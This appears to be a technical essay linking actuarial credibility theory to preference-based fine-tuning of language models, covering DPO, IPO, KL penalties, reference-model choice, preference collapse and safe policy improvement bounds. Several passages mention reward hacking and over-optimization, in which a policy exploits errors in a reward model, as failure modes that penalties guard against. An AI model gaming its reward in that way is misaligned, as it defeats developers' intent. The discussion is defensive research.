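Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior over responses and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, so training is a Bayesian update of a belief about which response to give. The credibility-weighted policy also rests on a Bayesian update, but of a belief about the reward, and the policy is chosen only after that update.

A real likelihood sharpens as observations accumulate, because each independent observation contributes another factor, and with enough of them the posterior settles on a single answer. The term exp(r/β) doesn't sharpen with more votes, because it depends on the share of raters who prefer B, not on how many have voted. Korbak and colleagues do explain the permanent part of the penalty well. They also separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Credibility weighting changes the target, not the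 training algorithm.

Taking exp(r/β) literally as a likelihood has the odd consequence that uncertainty about a response's reward makes the response more attractive. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) averages this likelihood over a normal posterior with mean μ and variance σ², which is equivalent to using a reward of μ + σ²/(2β). The paper also derives a pessimistic version, in which an adversary picks the reward distribution but is penalized for departing from the posterior. This version gives a reward of μ − σ²/(2β), whereas the linearity argument gives μ.

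With 5 comparisons in the running example, μ is 0.4 and the posterior variance is (1 − Z) · 0.2 = 0.16. For simplicity, we assume A's reward is known. At β = 1, B's probability is similar under all three methods, at 0.29 under the likelihood reading, 0.27 with the plain mean and 0.26 under the pessimistic version. At β = 0.1, the probabilities are more than 0.999, 0.93 and less than 0.005, respectively, so how developers handle uncertainty matters much more when β is small. Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic version against reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model. But they note that the β in the adversary's cost need not equal the one in the penalty, and a larger β in the adversary's cost would bring the answer closer to the plain mean.

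### One pair of responses under DPO and IPO

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward to shrink, so it is worth seeing what its loss does with small samples. Suppose that B has won w of n comparisons with A. Let h be the margin, the amount by which training has raised the log odds of B against A:

h = log(π(B)/π(A)) − log(π_ref(B)/π_ref(A))

The DPO loss for this pair is −w · log σ(βh) − (n − w) · log σ(−βh). It is smallest when σ(βh) equals the observed share of wins, w/n, which means

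βh = log( w/(n − w) )

If B has won every comparison, the right side is infinite for every value of β, as with the single comparison described earlier. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that this can happen even when the true preference is moderate. If 80% of raters prefer B, B still has about an even chance of winning its first three comparisons. They also ran DPO on three responses, with one comparison for each pair and results that formed a consistent ranking. At every penalty strength they tried, the policy converged to always giving the top response. They add that the opposite case is more common when there are many possible responses, because a response that appears once and loses gets a probability of zero.

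Their alternative, identity preference optimization or IPO, replaces the log odds of winning with the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. In practice, each comparison asks for a margin of 1/(2β) in favor of the winner, and the loss is the squared distance from that target:

w · (h − 1/(2β))² + (n − w) · (h + 1/(2β))²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

h = (w/n − 1/2)/β

This margin is always finite, and a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, as it should. But the formula uses only the share of wins, so one win out of one gives the same margin, 1/(2β), as 100 wins out of 100.

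Now give the probability that a rater prefers B a Beta(a, a) prior, which favors neither response. Substituting the posterior mean, (w + a)/(n + 2a), for w/n in the IPO margin gives

h = n/(n + 2a) · (w/n − 1/2)/β

The new factor is exactly Bühlmann's, with k = 2a. The match is exact because the IPO margin is linear in the number of wins, and credibility estimates must be linear in the observations, as van Rijn and colleagues state in their definition. DPO takes a logarithm first, which breaks the linearity. Multiplying an infinite estimate by Z also leaves it infinite, so for DPO the prior has to enter before the logarithm. With a Beta(10, 10) prior, for which k = 20, the margins at β = 1 are:

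| Wins for B | DPO | IPO | IPO with the prior | DPO reward with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 22 of 25 | 1.99 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 100 of 100 | infinite | 0.50 | 0.42 | 2.44 |
| 880 of 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 1.93 |

The last column is the posterior mean of the log odds. For 22 wins out of 25, this is 0.92, while multiplying the raw estimate by Z gives 1.11. The rule Z · r is therefore approximate for Bradley-Terry rewards, and it overstates the reward when the estimate is large and the sample is small.

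Even a perfect margin constrains only the relative probability of two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that DPO and IPO limit how far the ratio of two probabilities moves, but either probability can still move a long way. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and a third response C probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. A policy that gives them 0.04, 0.01 and 0.95 has a margin of zero between A and B, although it now produces C almost every time. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) similarly criticizes DPO for regularizing only on the pairs in the data set, and adds a KL penalty over everything the model might write. Applying a credibility factor to the margins would not solve this problem. The version derived above avoids it by shrinking the reward inside the full objective, where the KL term covers every response.

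### Early stopping and shared parameters

Real training runs rarely reach these extremes. When DPO trains on a single comparison, the margin grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so it is still finite when training stops. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also suggest that the older method is more robust in practice because developers regularize its separate reward model.

Early stopping can act like a credibility factor. Suppose IPO makes one pass through the data, and each comparison closes 5% of the gap between the current margin and the target. If training starts from the reference model, the expected margin after n comparisons of a pair is its full value times 1 − 0.95^n. This weight is 0.05 after one comparison, 0.23 after 5 and 0.98 after 80, while Bühlmann's factor with k = 20 is 0.05, 0.20 and 0.80. So a run with a fixed β may already give less weight to preferences based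 on few comparisons. The strength of this effect depends on the learning rate and the number of passes, which developers usually choose for other reasons, and many passes would remove it.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) builds a similar effect into reward model training. After each pass over the data, it moves the recorded labels toward the model's current predictions. If a response seldom appears, its reward has barely changed by then, so its labels soften before they can change that reward much.

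Shared parameters matter more. A network can't set the margin of each pair separately, and a single comparison that contradicts thousands of similar ones has little influence. The simplest case is a policy whose log probabilities are linear in a fixed list of features, such as length or the presence of a source. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) shows that IPO then becomes ordinary least squares, with the solution

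θ = (1/(2β)) · (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ1

Here θ holds the feature weights, each row of X is the winner's features minus the loser's, and 1 is a column of ones. If the only feature is an indicator for one pair, XᵀX equals n and the solution is the IPO margin from before. Adding k to XᵀX, as ridge regression does to keep weights small, multiplies that margin by n/(n + k), so in this model a standard penalty on large weights is a credibility formula. Actuaries have worked on such links for decades. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) cites a hierarchical credibility regression from 1980 and a discussion of credibility as penalized regression.

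### Choosing the group

An insurer usually knows what its groups are, but in preference data a group could be a prompt, a topic, a rater or a single response, and each choice changes n, k and the complement of credibility.

Treating each prompt as a group is the most obvious choice, but it is often the least useful because preference data sets commonly contain only one comparison per prompt. The formula adds something only when the amount of evidence, n, varies between groups. If n is 1 for every prompt, the penalty is always β(1 + k), and credibility weighting amounts to choosing a larger β.

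Prompts work better as groups when a program scores the answers, because the model can then attempt each prompt several times. Three papers apply shrinkage in such settings. *EBPO* (2026) mixes the average score on a prompt with the policy's success rate over all prompts. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests a Beta prior shared by all prompts, which gives the same formula as the one above for raters. Estimates of success rates with this prior were more accurate than the raw average, but discounted Beta-Bernoulli estimation, which has to be tuned, had an even lower error. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) derives a similar weight for rewards with normal noise and a normal prior.

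EBPO and the James-Stein method are the closest methods in the literature to the credibility-weighted policy. Both use the shrunken average as a baseline, which training subtracts from each reward to make the updates less noisy. Subtracting the same amount from every response's reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the baseline helps training reach that policy more reliably without moving it toward the reference model.

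If each response is a group, n is the number of comparisons it has appeared in, and shrinkage can change the ranking. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) assumes that the rewards of different actions are normally distributed around an average for their context. The best estimate of an action's reward is then a mixture of the prediction for that action and the average. In the study's simulations, moderate shrinkage made estimates of a policy's value more accurate. This grouping is limited in practice for language models because almost every long response is unique, so nearly all of them have an n of 0 or 1.

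Pooling by topic gives larger samples but ignores differences between prompts. A hierarchy can use both topic-level and prompt-level data. Suppose that B is the more concise of two answers, and that 5 comparisons on this prompt give it an estimated advantage of 2. Across the whole topic, raters favor concise answers by 1, and a weight of 0.9 shrinks that estimate to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. This shrunken estimate replaces zero as the complement for the prompt. With k still at 20, the combined estimate is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.12, which gives B a probability of 0.43 instead of 0.27. If raters on this topic had favored long answers, the same 5 comparisons would have moved the policy much less. Grouping by rater works the same way, with the pooled judgments of all raters as the complement.

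Fixed topics have arbitrary borders, but a model can instead learn which groups resemble each other. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this approach to self-driving cars, which have short records in few cities. Its model learns how similar the cars' operating conditions are and uses that similarity to apply existing evidence to a city with no record. In a limiting case, the model reduces to the Bühlmann-Straub formula.

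### Counting evidence when a network generalizes

A reward model carries evidence from prompt to prompt in a comparable way, so no simple count of comparisons will serve as n. A better measure is how much the data have reduced the uncertainty. In Bühlmann's model, the variance that remains after n observations is (1 − Z)τ². If v is the posterior variance of a reward difference, however the model arrived at it, turning this around gives

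Z = 1 − v/τ² and effective n = k · (τ²/v − 1)

*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) describes the corresponding quantity for linear rewards. Uncertainty about an action depends on how often it has been tried when actions are separate, but on the posterior variance in the direction of its features when actions share features. That variance can be small even for an action that nobody has tried.

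It can also stay large despite a lot of data. Suppose that B is more concise than A and, unlike A, uses a table, and that each feature accounts for half of the prior variance of 0.2. Raters have made 400 comparisons between answers that differed in concision and none between answers that differed in the use of tables. The variance from concision falls from 0.1 to 0.009, while the variance from table use stays at 0.1. Z is therefore 0.45, and the 400 comparisons are equivalent to about 17 direct comparisons of A and B. No number of additional comparisons of the same kind would raise this effective number above 20.

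Ordinary reward models don't supply v. Hahami and colleagues suggest training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree, or placing a Bayesian posterior on one model's last layer. They calculate that with five models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. If the true Z were 0.5, an error of that size would give 0.15 or 0.85. Models that share a pretrained network can also make the same mistake, which makes v look small where the evidence is poor.

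Adding a credibility factor also risks shrinking rewards twice. A reward model trained with weight penalties or early stopping already pulls poorly supported rewards toward a common value, as the least-squares case shows. If its output is close to a posterior mean, the linearity argument implies that the output should be used unchanged, and multiplying by Z would discount the same uncertainty again. A developer would need to check the reward model on fresh comparisons before adding the factor. If raters prefer B as often as its reward predicts, both where evidence is thin and where it is plentiful, the reward model already applies the needed shrinkage.

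## Whether a reference model can serve as the collective prior

The credibility-weighted policy relies on the reference model where evidence is scarce, as an insurer relies on the collective mean. The collective mean is an average over similar groups, and it measures the same thing as the group's own record, the cost of claims. A reference model, by contrast, is trained to predict web pages and imitate sample answers. Few of those texts record anyone's judgment about which of two responses is better, so the model may be a poor substitute for missing comparisons.

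*The Complement of Credibility* (Boor, 1996) lists six criteria for choosing a complement. It should predict next year's costs accurately and without bias, its errors should be independent of those in the group's record, its data should be available, it should be easy to calculate, and its relation to the group should be explainable. The independence criterion was new to the actuarial literature. *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* (Actuarial Standards Board, 2013), which guides US actuaries, adds that outside data should resemble the group's in characteristics such as demographics and coverage. Actuaries should not use data that differ in such ways if they cannot adjust them.

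A reference model easily meets the practical criteria. Developers already have one, and computing its probabilities takes little extra work. Its relation to the policy is also easy to explain, since it is usually the same model before preference training. However, its probabilities are only loosely related to the quality of a response, because they mainly measure how typical the response is of the text the model learned from.

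### Accuracy and bias

One rough test of a reference model's accuracy is how often it gives the better of two responses the higher probability. Liu, Liu and Cohan measured this in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) for two instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, using pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored. The models favored the better response in 43.5% and 43.9% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. Length probably explains part of this, since each added token lowers a response's total probability and GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers. But the KL penalty uses total probability, so a policy that matched either reference model would still give the worse response more probability in most of these pairs.

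An insurer's collective mean is too high for some groups and too low for others, but these errors cancel across the portfolio, whereas a reference model's errors need not cancel across prompts. Actuaries face a similar problem when their only comparable data come from elsewhere, and they adjust the data. Boor describes Harwayne's method for rating a class of business in one state using data on the same class in other states. In Boor's example, the class costs 3.13 per unit of exposure in the other states, but other classes also cost more there than in the home state. Rescaling the figures to the home state's general cost level lowers the complement to 2.39. A developer could similarly add topic averages to the complement, as in the earlier example of concise answers, and estimate them from comparisons kept out of training.

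### Independence

Mixing two estimates helps less when they make the same mistakes. Let e₁ be the typical error of the group's record, e₂ that of the complement, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. Boor shows that the best mixture has an average squared error of

e₁² · e₂² · (1 − ρ²) / (e₁² + e₂² − 2ρe₁e₂)

The formula treats the two errors alike, so the complement's accuracy matters as much as the record's. The best weight on the record is

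Z = (e₂² − ρe₁e₂) / (e₁² + e₂² − 2ρe₁e₂)

In the earlier example with 50 worker-years, independent errors of 6 and 3 gave a Z of 0.2 and a typical error of 2.7 for the mixture. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, Z falls to 0.11 and the mixture's typical error rises to 2.9. At a correlation of 0.5, Z is zero, so the record adds nothing.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) describes the standard setup, in which raters compare two responses sampled from the reference model. Independence still holds, because the sampling only determines which responses raters see, and the random error in their votes on a given pair does not depend on the reference model's probabilities. But a response with a reference probability of 0.001 has only an 18% chance of appearing at least once in 100 sampled pairs, so if that probability is too low, the comparisons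 will rarely expose the mistake.

The reward model and the reference model can also share errors for other reasons. For InstructGPT, the same team of contractors wrote sample answers and ranked responses, so any peculiar taste of the team could affect both. Developers tend to build the reward model from the instruction-tuned model, so the two may misjudge the same texts. In such cases, agreement between the reward model and the reference model is weaker confirmation than it seems.

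The clearest breach is a reference model that has already learned from the same comparisons. In one of Boor's examples, a class of business cost $50 per unit last year. He rejects the class's own three-year average of $64 as a complement, partly because it includes last year, and prefers the $55 average of a wider group. He later added an erratum (2004) warning that an insurer's current rates are a mostly independent complement only if they do not already reflect the record. If a developer trains on the same comparisons twice and moves the reference to the trained policy in between, the final log odds are

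reference log odds + 2r/β

This is the same as halving the penalty, which in the two-response example raises B's probability from 0.65 to 0.93.

Experiments nevertheless show benefits from this kind of double counting. *Pre-DPO* (2025) split a preference data set in half and found that a reference model trained on the same half as the policy worked better than one trained on the other half. The paper's explanation is that such a reference model is better at identifying which pairs should get the most weight in training. Alternatively, the original penalty may have been too strong. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared moving the reference to the current policy at intervals with dividing β by the number of rounds, which has the same optimal policy if every round converges. The falling β clearly beat a fixed one, so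 part of the benefit comes from a weaker penalty, but moving the reference worked better still.

### Pretraining on market data

In *Adjusting Manual Rates to Own Experience*, Dutang, Spedicato and Guibert (2025) tested the closest insurance counterpart to pretraining followed by preference training. They used agricultural insurance data from a European pool, with about 748,000 rows covering 11 years of the whole market and 82,000 rows covering five years of one company. They trained each method on the company's data, on the market's data, and on both, to predict the company's claim numbers in the final year. To use both, they adapted the machine learning models from the market to the company, and they added a level to the credibility model's hierarchy to separate the company from the market.

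The table gives the root mean squared error, which large misses dominate, with the mean absolute error in parentheses.

| Method | Company data | Market data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 4,912 (249) | 3,066 (187) | 3,199 (179) |
| Neural network | 4,977 (269) | 3,195 (208) | 3,368 (202) |
| Hierarchical credibility | 5,724 (267) | 3,154 (199) | 5,126 (246) |

Market data reduced the squared-error measure for boosted trees by 38%. Adapting the trees to the company then improved typical predictions slightly and made large misses slightly worse. Dutang and colleagues call the adapted trees best on root mean squared error, but the market version ranks first in their results table. The credibility model did much worse with both data sets than with market data alone, which they attribute to the extra weight it gave the company's data. Two other credibility models, built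 on different variables, had errors between 4,192 and 4,584 whichever data they used.

These results favor a strong complement, though they come from one company and one test year, and the market file includes the company's own records. The comparison with language models is also loose, because the market data recorded claims, which the company wanted to predict, and described them with the same variables. A reward model pretrained on other people's comparisons would be a closer equivalent than a model of web text.

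### Changing the reference model

Liu, Liu and Cohan also trained their two models by DPO with different reference models. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The table shows the best score across several values of β.

| Trained model | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
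|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The two outside reference models scored 20.55 and 34.40 themselves, and the stronger one was not always the better choice. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that a reference model must also resemble the model in training. Mistral 7B shares a base model with the reference that worked better for it, and Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2. Their suggestion is close to the actuarial standard's requirement of similar characteristics, although four pairings are weak evidence for it.

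The best β was 1.0 for both successful pairings, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when each model served as its own reference. Credibility theory predicts this pattern, because if the truth lies closer to the complement, τ² is smaller, k is larger, and the complement should get more weight. But Mistral's best score of 20.25 is close to its reference model's 20.55, so much of the gain may have come from imitating a better model.

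Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, found that the choice of reference model mattered little. They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on 5,000 comparisons, using seven reference models with up to 14 billion parameters. They liken the reference model to the zero in ridge regression, which pulls coefficients toward zero although nobody believes that zero is the right answer. They see the reference model as just "a check on grammatical coherence". They measured whether the trained model ranks existing responses correctly, but did not assess the text it writes, which may partly explain their disagreement with Liu, Liu and Cohan.

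### Several reference models at once

A developer who is unsure which reference model to trust can penalize divergence from several. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* gives the exact solution when the penalty is β times a weighted sum of divergences, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on that add up to 1. Every divergence contains the same log π(y) term, so the sum equals a single divergence from a weighted geometric mean, plus a constant. For two reference models, the optimal policy is

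π(y) ∝ π₁(y)^α₁ · π₂(y)^α₂ · exp(r(y)/β)

The complement's log odds are then the weighted average of the two models' log odds, and one very low probability can dominate that average. Suppose A and B are the only responses. If one model gives B a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.0001, then with equal weights B's starting probability is 0.01. If the developer swaps the two distributions inside each KL divergence, the arithmetic mean replaces the geometric mean, and B's starting probability is 0.25.

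The theory takes the weights as given. *Credibility Based on Accuracy* (Boor, 1992) shows that the best weight for an estimate is proportional to its accuracy, less the extent to which the estimates share errors. The most successful scheme that Wu and Echarghaoui devised similarly weights each reference model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. But for six of the seven candidate reference models, DPO with that model alone beat every mixture on one data set and all but one mixture on the other. Wu and Echarghaoui did not test the exact solution, however. Their mixtures used an earlier approximation or a weighted sum of separate DPO losses, and some runs failed numerically.

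### Preference collapse

In credibility theory, the complement's weight vanishes as the record grows. The penalty β(1 + k/n) falls only to β, and the policy's log odds are

reference log odds + Z · r/β

The reference model's log odds count in full whatever the value of Z. The reference model has a weight of 1 − Z, which falls to zero at Z = 1, only when it is mixed with the fully trusting policy, and that policy already contains the reference model.

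Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to this permanent influence. Suppose the reward is exactly right, β is 1, and 40% of raters prefer B to A. The trained policy gives B 40% if the reference model gives A and B equal probability, but only 0.7% if the reference model gives B 1%. If the reference model gives B zero probability, no reward can raise it. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, which more comparisons cannot fix.

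In Xiao and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model often assigned almost all of the probability of a pair of randomly generated responses to one of them. This imbalance probably exaggerates the danger to minority views. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length cause much of it, and the relevant probability is the total over all wordings of a view, of which there can be thousands. If all wordings of a view have the same reward, the formula applies to these totals too, so the bias remains, but the totals are likely to be less lopsided.

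A weak penalty can also nearly erase a minority preference. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the same 40% support leaves B with a probability of 1.7%, because the majority's preference outweighs the penalty. Matching the raters' proportions is not always desirable either, since a good model should not give a wrong answer to a factual question 40% of the time just because 40% of raters chose it.

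A closer copy of the actuarial formula would shrink the reference model's own log odds:

(1 − Z) · reference log odds + Z · r/β

In the running example with 80 comparisons, this gives B a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.55. With unlimited data, the probability approaches 0.88, the share of raters who prefer B. When Z = 1 and β = 1, this method is the one Xiao and colleagues propose, which drops the reference model and rewards varied output instead.

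Applied directly, that method made OPT-1.3B produce unreadable text. The text's perplexity, a measure of its unpredictability, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 7.15 with the method and 5.48 with the KL penalty. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and raters have never compared them. With almost no evidence about these strings, a credibility formula applied to each response separately would give nearly all the weight to the reference model.

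The version that worked similarly keeps the KL penalty only for responses whose reference probability is below a threshold. This reduced the gap between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B, although the researchers did not check the result against fresh human judgments. In this version, the reference model screens out nonsense without choosing among sensible answers, which is close to the role Wu and Echarghaoui give it.

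A developer may reply that the pull toward the reference model is meant to be permanent. Protection against errors in the reward can fade as the errors do, but the penalty is still needed for other purposes, such as preserving fluency and old skills. The reference model is then part of the goal, so Boor's tests of accuracy and independence no longer apply to it. This is reasonable, but wanting to preserve grammar and arithmetic does not justify preserving the reference model's leanings on questions where raters disagree. A single β protects both, whereas a threshold like the one Xiao and colleagues used, or a complement adjusted by topic, would let a developer keep the skills without the leanings.

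## Theorems on when the data justify leaving the reference model

The credibility-weighted policy gives the best average result if its assumptions about groups and noise hold, but a developer who will train only one model may prefer a proof that, with the data at hand, the new policy is unlikely to be worse than the reference model. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset and can't try new actions, have proved several results of this kind. The results seem to conflict on whether to add a penalty for uncertainty, mainly because the researchers measure success differently.

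### Rules based on counts

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proposed the simplest rule, SPIBB. It needs a record of decisions by an existing policy, the baseline, which corresponds to the reference model. The learner counts how often the baseline took each action in each situation. If the count is below a threshold N₀, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that reach the threshold.

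Suppose the baseline gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the record contains them 40, 25 and 3 times, and N₀ is 20. C keeps its 0.2 however good or bad its three results look. If B has a higher estimated value than A, B gets the remaining 0.8 and A gets 0.

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true gain over the baseline ≥ estimated gain − (4V/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N₀) · log(2·S·M·2^S/δ) )

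Here S is the number of situations, M the number of actions, V the largest possible total reward, and γ a discount factor that makes each later step count a little less. A higher threshold strengthens the guarantee but lets the policy change the probability of fewer actions.

In the first test, an agent crossed a five-by-five grid, moving in its chosen direction only 75% of the time. The baseline policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which relies fully on the estimates, improved on the baseline on average but fairly often learned a disastrous policy. This happened even with large data sets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky result made those actions look excellent. A variant of SPIBB, which can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it, beat the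 baseline even when averaged over its worst 1% of runs. The variant has no guarantee, but it was safer than SPIBB itself in most of the experiments.

The experiments support the rule much better than the theorem does. For this grid, with δ = 0.05, γ = 0.95 and a threshold of 20, one of those tested, the error term in the guarantee is about 128, although the total reward can't exceed 1. Reducing the error term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) also found that such bounds become useful only with huge amounts of data. *More for Less* (2023) tightened the bounds, and its versions of SPIBB reached an optimal policy with less data than the original SPIBB.

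The benefit also depends on how good the baseline is. On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, ordinary reinforcement learning was safe and did better than SPIBB on small data sets. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe. This agrees with credibility theory, in which a poor complement deserves little weight.

### An error budget

A fixed threshold treats 19 observations like none and 20 like a million. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. Each action a, seen n_a times, has an error bound

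e(a) = √( (2/n_a) · log(2·S·M/δ) )

and in every situation the new policy π must stay close enough to the baseline π_b to satisfy

Σ e(a) · |π(a) − π_b(a)| ≤ ε

A small change to a rarely seen action can use as much of the budget ε as a large change to a common one. SPIBB is the special case in which the error is infinite below the threshold and ε/2 above it.

For a problem with one step, such as choosing a single response to a prompt, the guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let r be the true rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r̂ the estimates. Then

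true gain = Σ (π − π_b) · r̂ + Σ (π − π_b) · (r − r̂) ≥ estimated gain − Σ |π − π_b| · e ≥ estimated gain − ε

If the estimated gain is larger than ε and the error bounds hold, the policy is better than the baseline. Nadjahi and colleagues proved a similar bound for problems with many steps, for policies that also pass a test of improvement in every situation. They also claimed a more general guarantee under an assumption about how errors spread from one step to the next. Scholl and colleagues showed that the methods were not provably safe as claimed and developed corrected versions that are.

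On the random problems with a strong baseline, the soft rule beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. Nadjahi and colleagues also tested it on a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts, using neural networks and 10,000 recorded steps. Positions in this task vary continuously and almost never repeat, so they replaced counts with a sum of similarities to recorded steps. A standard network trained on these data averaged 0.22 and scored −1, the worst possible result, in the worst tenth of its runs. With the best settings, the worst tenth of runs under either SPIBB or the soft rule scored higher than the baseline's average.

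### Full and partial credibility

SPIBB resembles the actuaries' rule of full credibility without partial credibility, because it relies on the data alone when there are enough observations and ignores them otherwise. The soft rule resembles partial credibility, and in both the influence of the data grows with the square root of the number of observations.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, with n observations each, and the baseline gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2. Moving probability q from A to B uses 2q · e of the allowance ε. Since e is proportional to 1/√n, the largest permitted move grows as √n. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, moving all of A's probability to B requires about 90 observations of each response. With fewer observations, the policy can move a fraction √(n/90) of it, just as the limited-fluctuation rule gives a group with n claims a weight of √(n/1,082).

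| Observations of each response | SPIBB with a threshold of 90 | Error budget | Bühlmann's factor with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

The last two columns are close only because of the values chosen for ε and k. The budget limits how much probability can move, whereas Bühlmann's factor shrinks the reward. The count rules have the same main fault as the square-root formula, because neither N₀ nor ε depends on how much actions really differ.

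Still, both rules relax the restraint where more samples support a change, which a fixed penalty doesn't do. Nadjahi and colleagues draw this contrast between the error budget and popular training methods that apply the same restraint everywhere to keep a policy close to an earlier one.

### Coverage

Counts are hard to use when a model can produce more responses than anyone could list. Theorists instead ask how well the data cover a whole policy. Suppose that raters score n responses sampled from the reference model, and that each score has a noise variance of s². Response y appears about n · π_ref(y) times, so its average score has a variance of about s²/(n · π_ref(y)). The estimated value of a policy π is the sum of these averages weighted by π(y), and its variance is therefore

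(s²/n) · C, where C = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y)

The coverage coefficient C equals 1 for the reference model itself and rises as the policy favors responses the reference model seldom gives, so a high value means poor coverage. A set of n samples is worth only n/C samples for judging the policy.

In the running example, the reference model gives B a probability of 0.2. A policy that always answers B has a C of 5, and the mixture that gives B a probability of 0.65 has a C of about 2.3. A policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response has a C of one million, and 10,000 samples from the reference model would probably not include that response. A reward model that generalizes well can do better than this calculation suggests, but only if the rare response resembles common ones in the ways that matter.

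The KL penalty grows slowly as coverage worsens. The KL divergence is log 5, or 1.6, for the policy that always answers B, and 13.8 for the one-in-a-million policy. This is less than a ninefold increase, while the variance of the estimate increases by a factor of 200,000. The chi-squared divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so it grows linearly with C, as the variance does.

### A penalty that falls with the data

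*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method based on this fact, called chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO. It changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm. This amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. χPO also limits how large the resulting reward differences can be.

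Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*, by true average reward and with no penalty subtracted. With high probability, the trained policy falls short of π* by at most a constant times

E·√C + β·C + E²/β, where E = V · e^(2R) · √( log(|Π|/δ)/n )

Here C is the coverage coefficient of π*, R the range of the rewards, |Π| the number of candidate policies, and V a limit on the reward differences that a candidate policy can imply. The first term is the error in judging π* from the data. The second is the loss from the penalty, which limits movement toward π* even when π* is better. The third is over-optimization, the loss from relying on a wrong reward, and it grows as β shrinks.

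If the developer knew C, the best choice would be β = E/√C, which makes the three terms equal and gives a total of 3E·√C. For when C is unknown, Huang and colleagues suggest setting β in proportion to E, and hence to 1/√n. The total is then at most 3E·C, so not knowing C can increase it by a factor of up to √C. They add that it is unclear how to choose the best β from data, because the best value depends on the coverage and true reward of policies, which the developer doesn't know.

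With 100 times as much data, this 1/√n schedule cuts the whole penalty to a tenth, while the credibility-weighted penalty, β + βk/n, keeps its first term and cuts only the second to a hundredth. Huang and colleagues can let the penalty vanish because they measure success only by reward, not by preserved skills or variety.

The theorem also can't supply a value for β. The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which raters almost always choose a much better response, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. At R = 4 the factor is about 3,000, and offsetting it would take 9 million times as much data. A developer can still use the result that β should fall as data accumulate, and perhaps the rate at which it should fall.

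### How far each penalty lets a response rise

The optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β) under the KL penalty, but only by about 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty in χPO. When R/β is 10, these limits are about 22,026 and 11.

Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the reward model wrongly scores it 10β above everything else. The optimal policy gives this response 69% of the time under the KL penalty, but less than 0.1% of the time under the mixed penalty. The mixed penalty limits the response just as much when the high score is correct, so a rare but excellent answer stays rare until β is very small.

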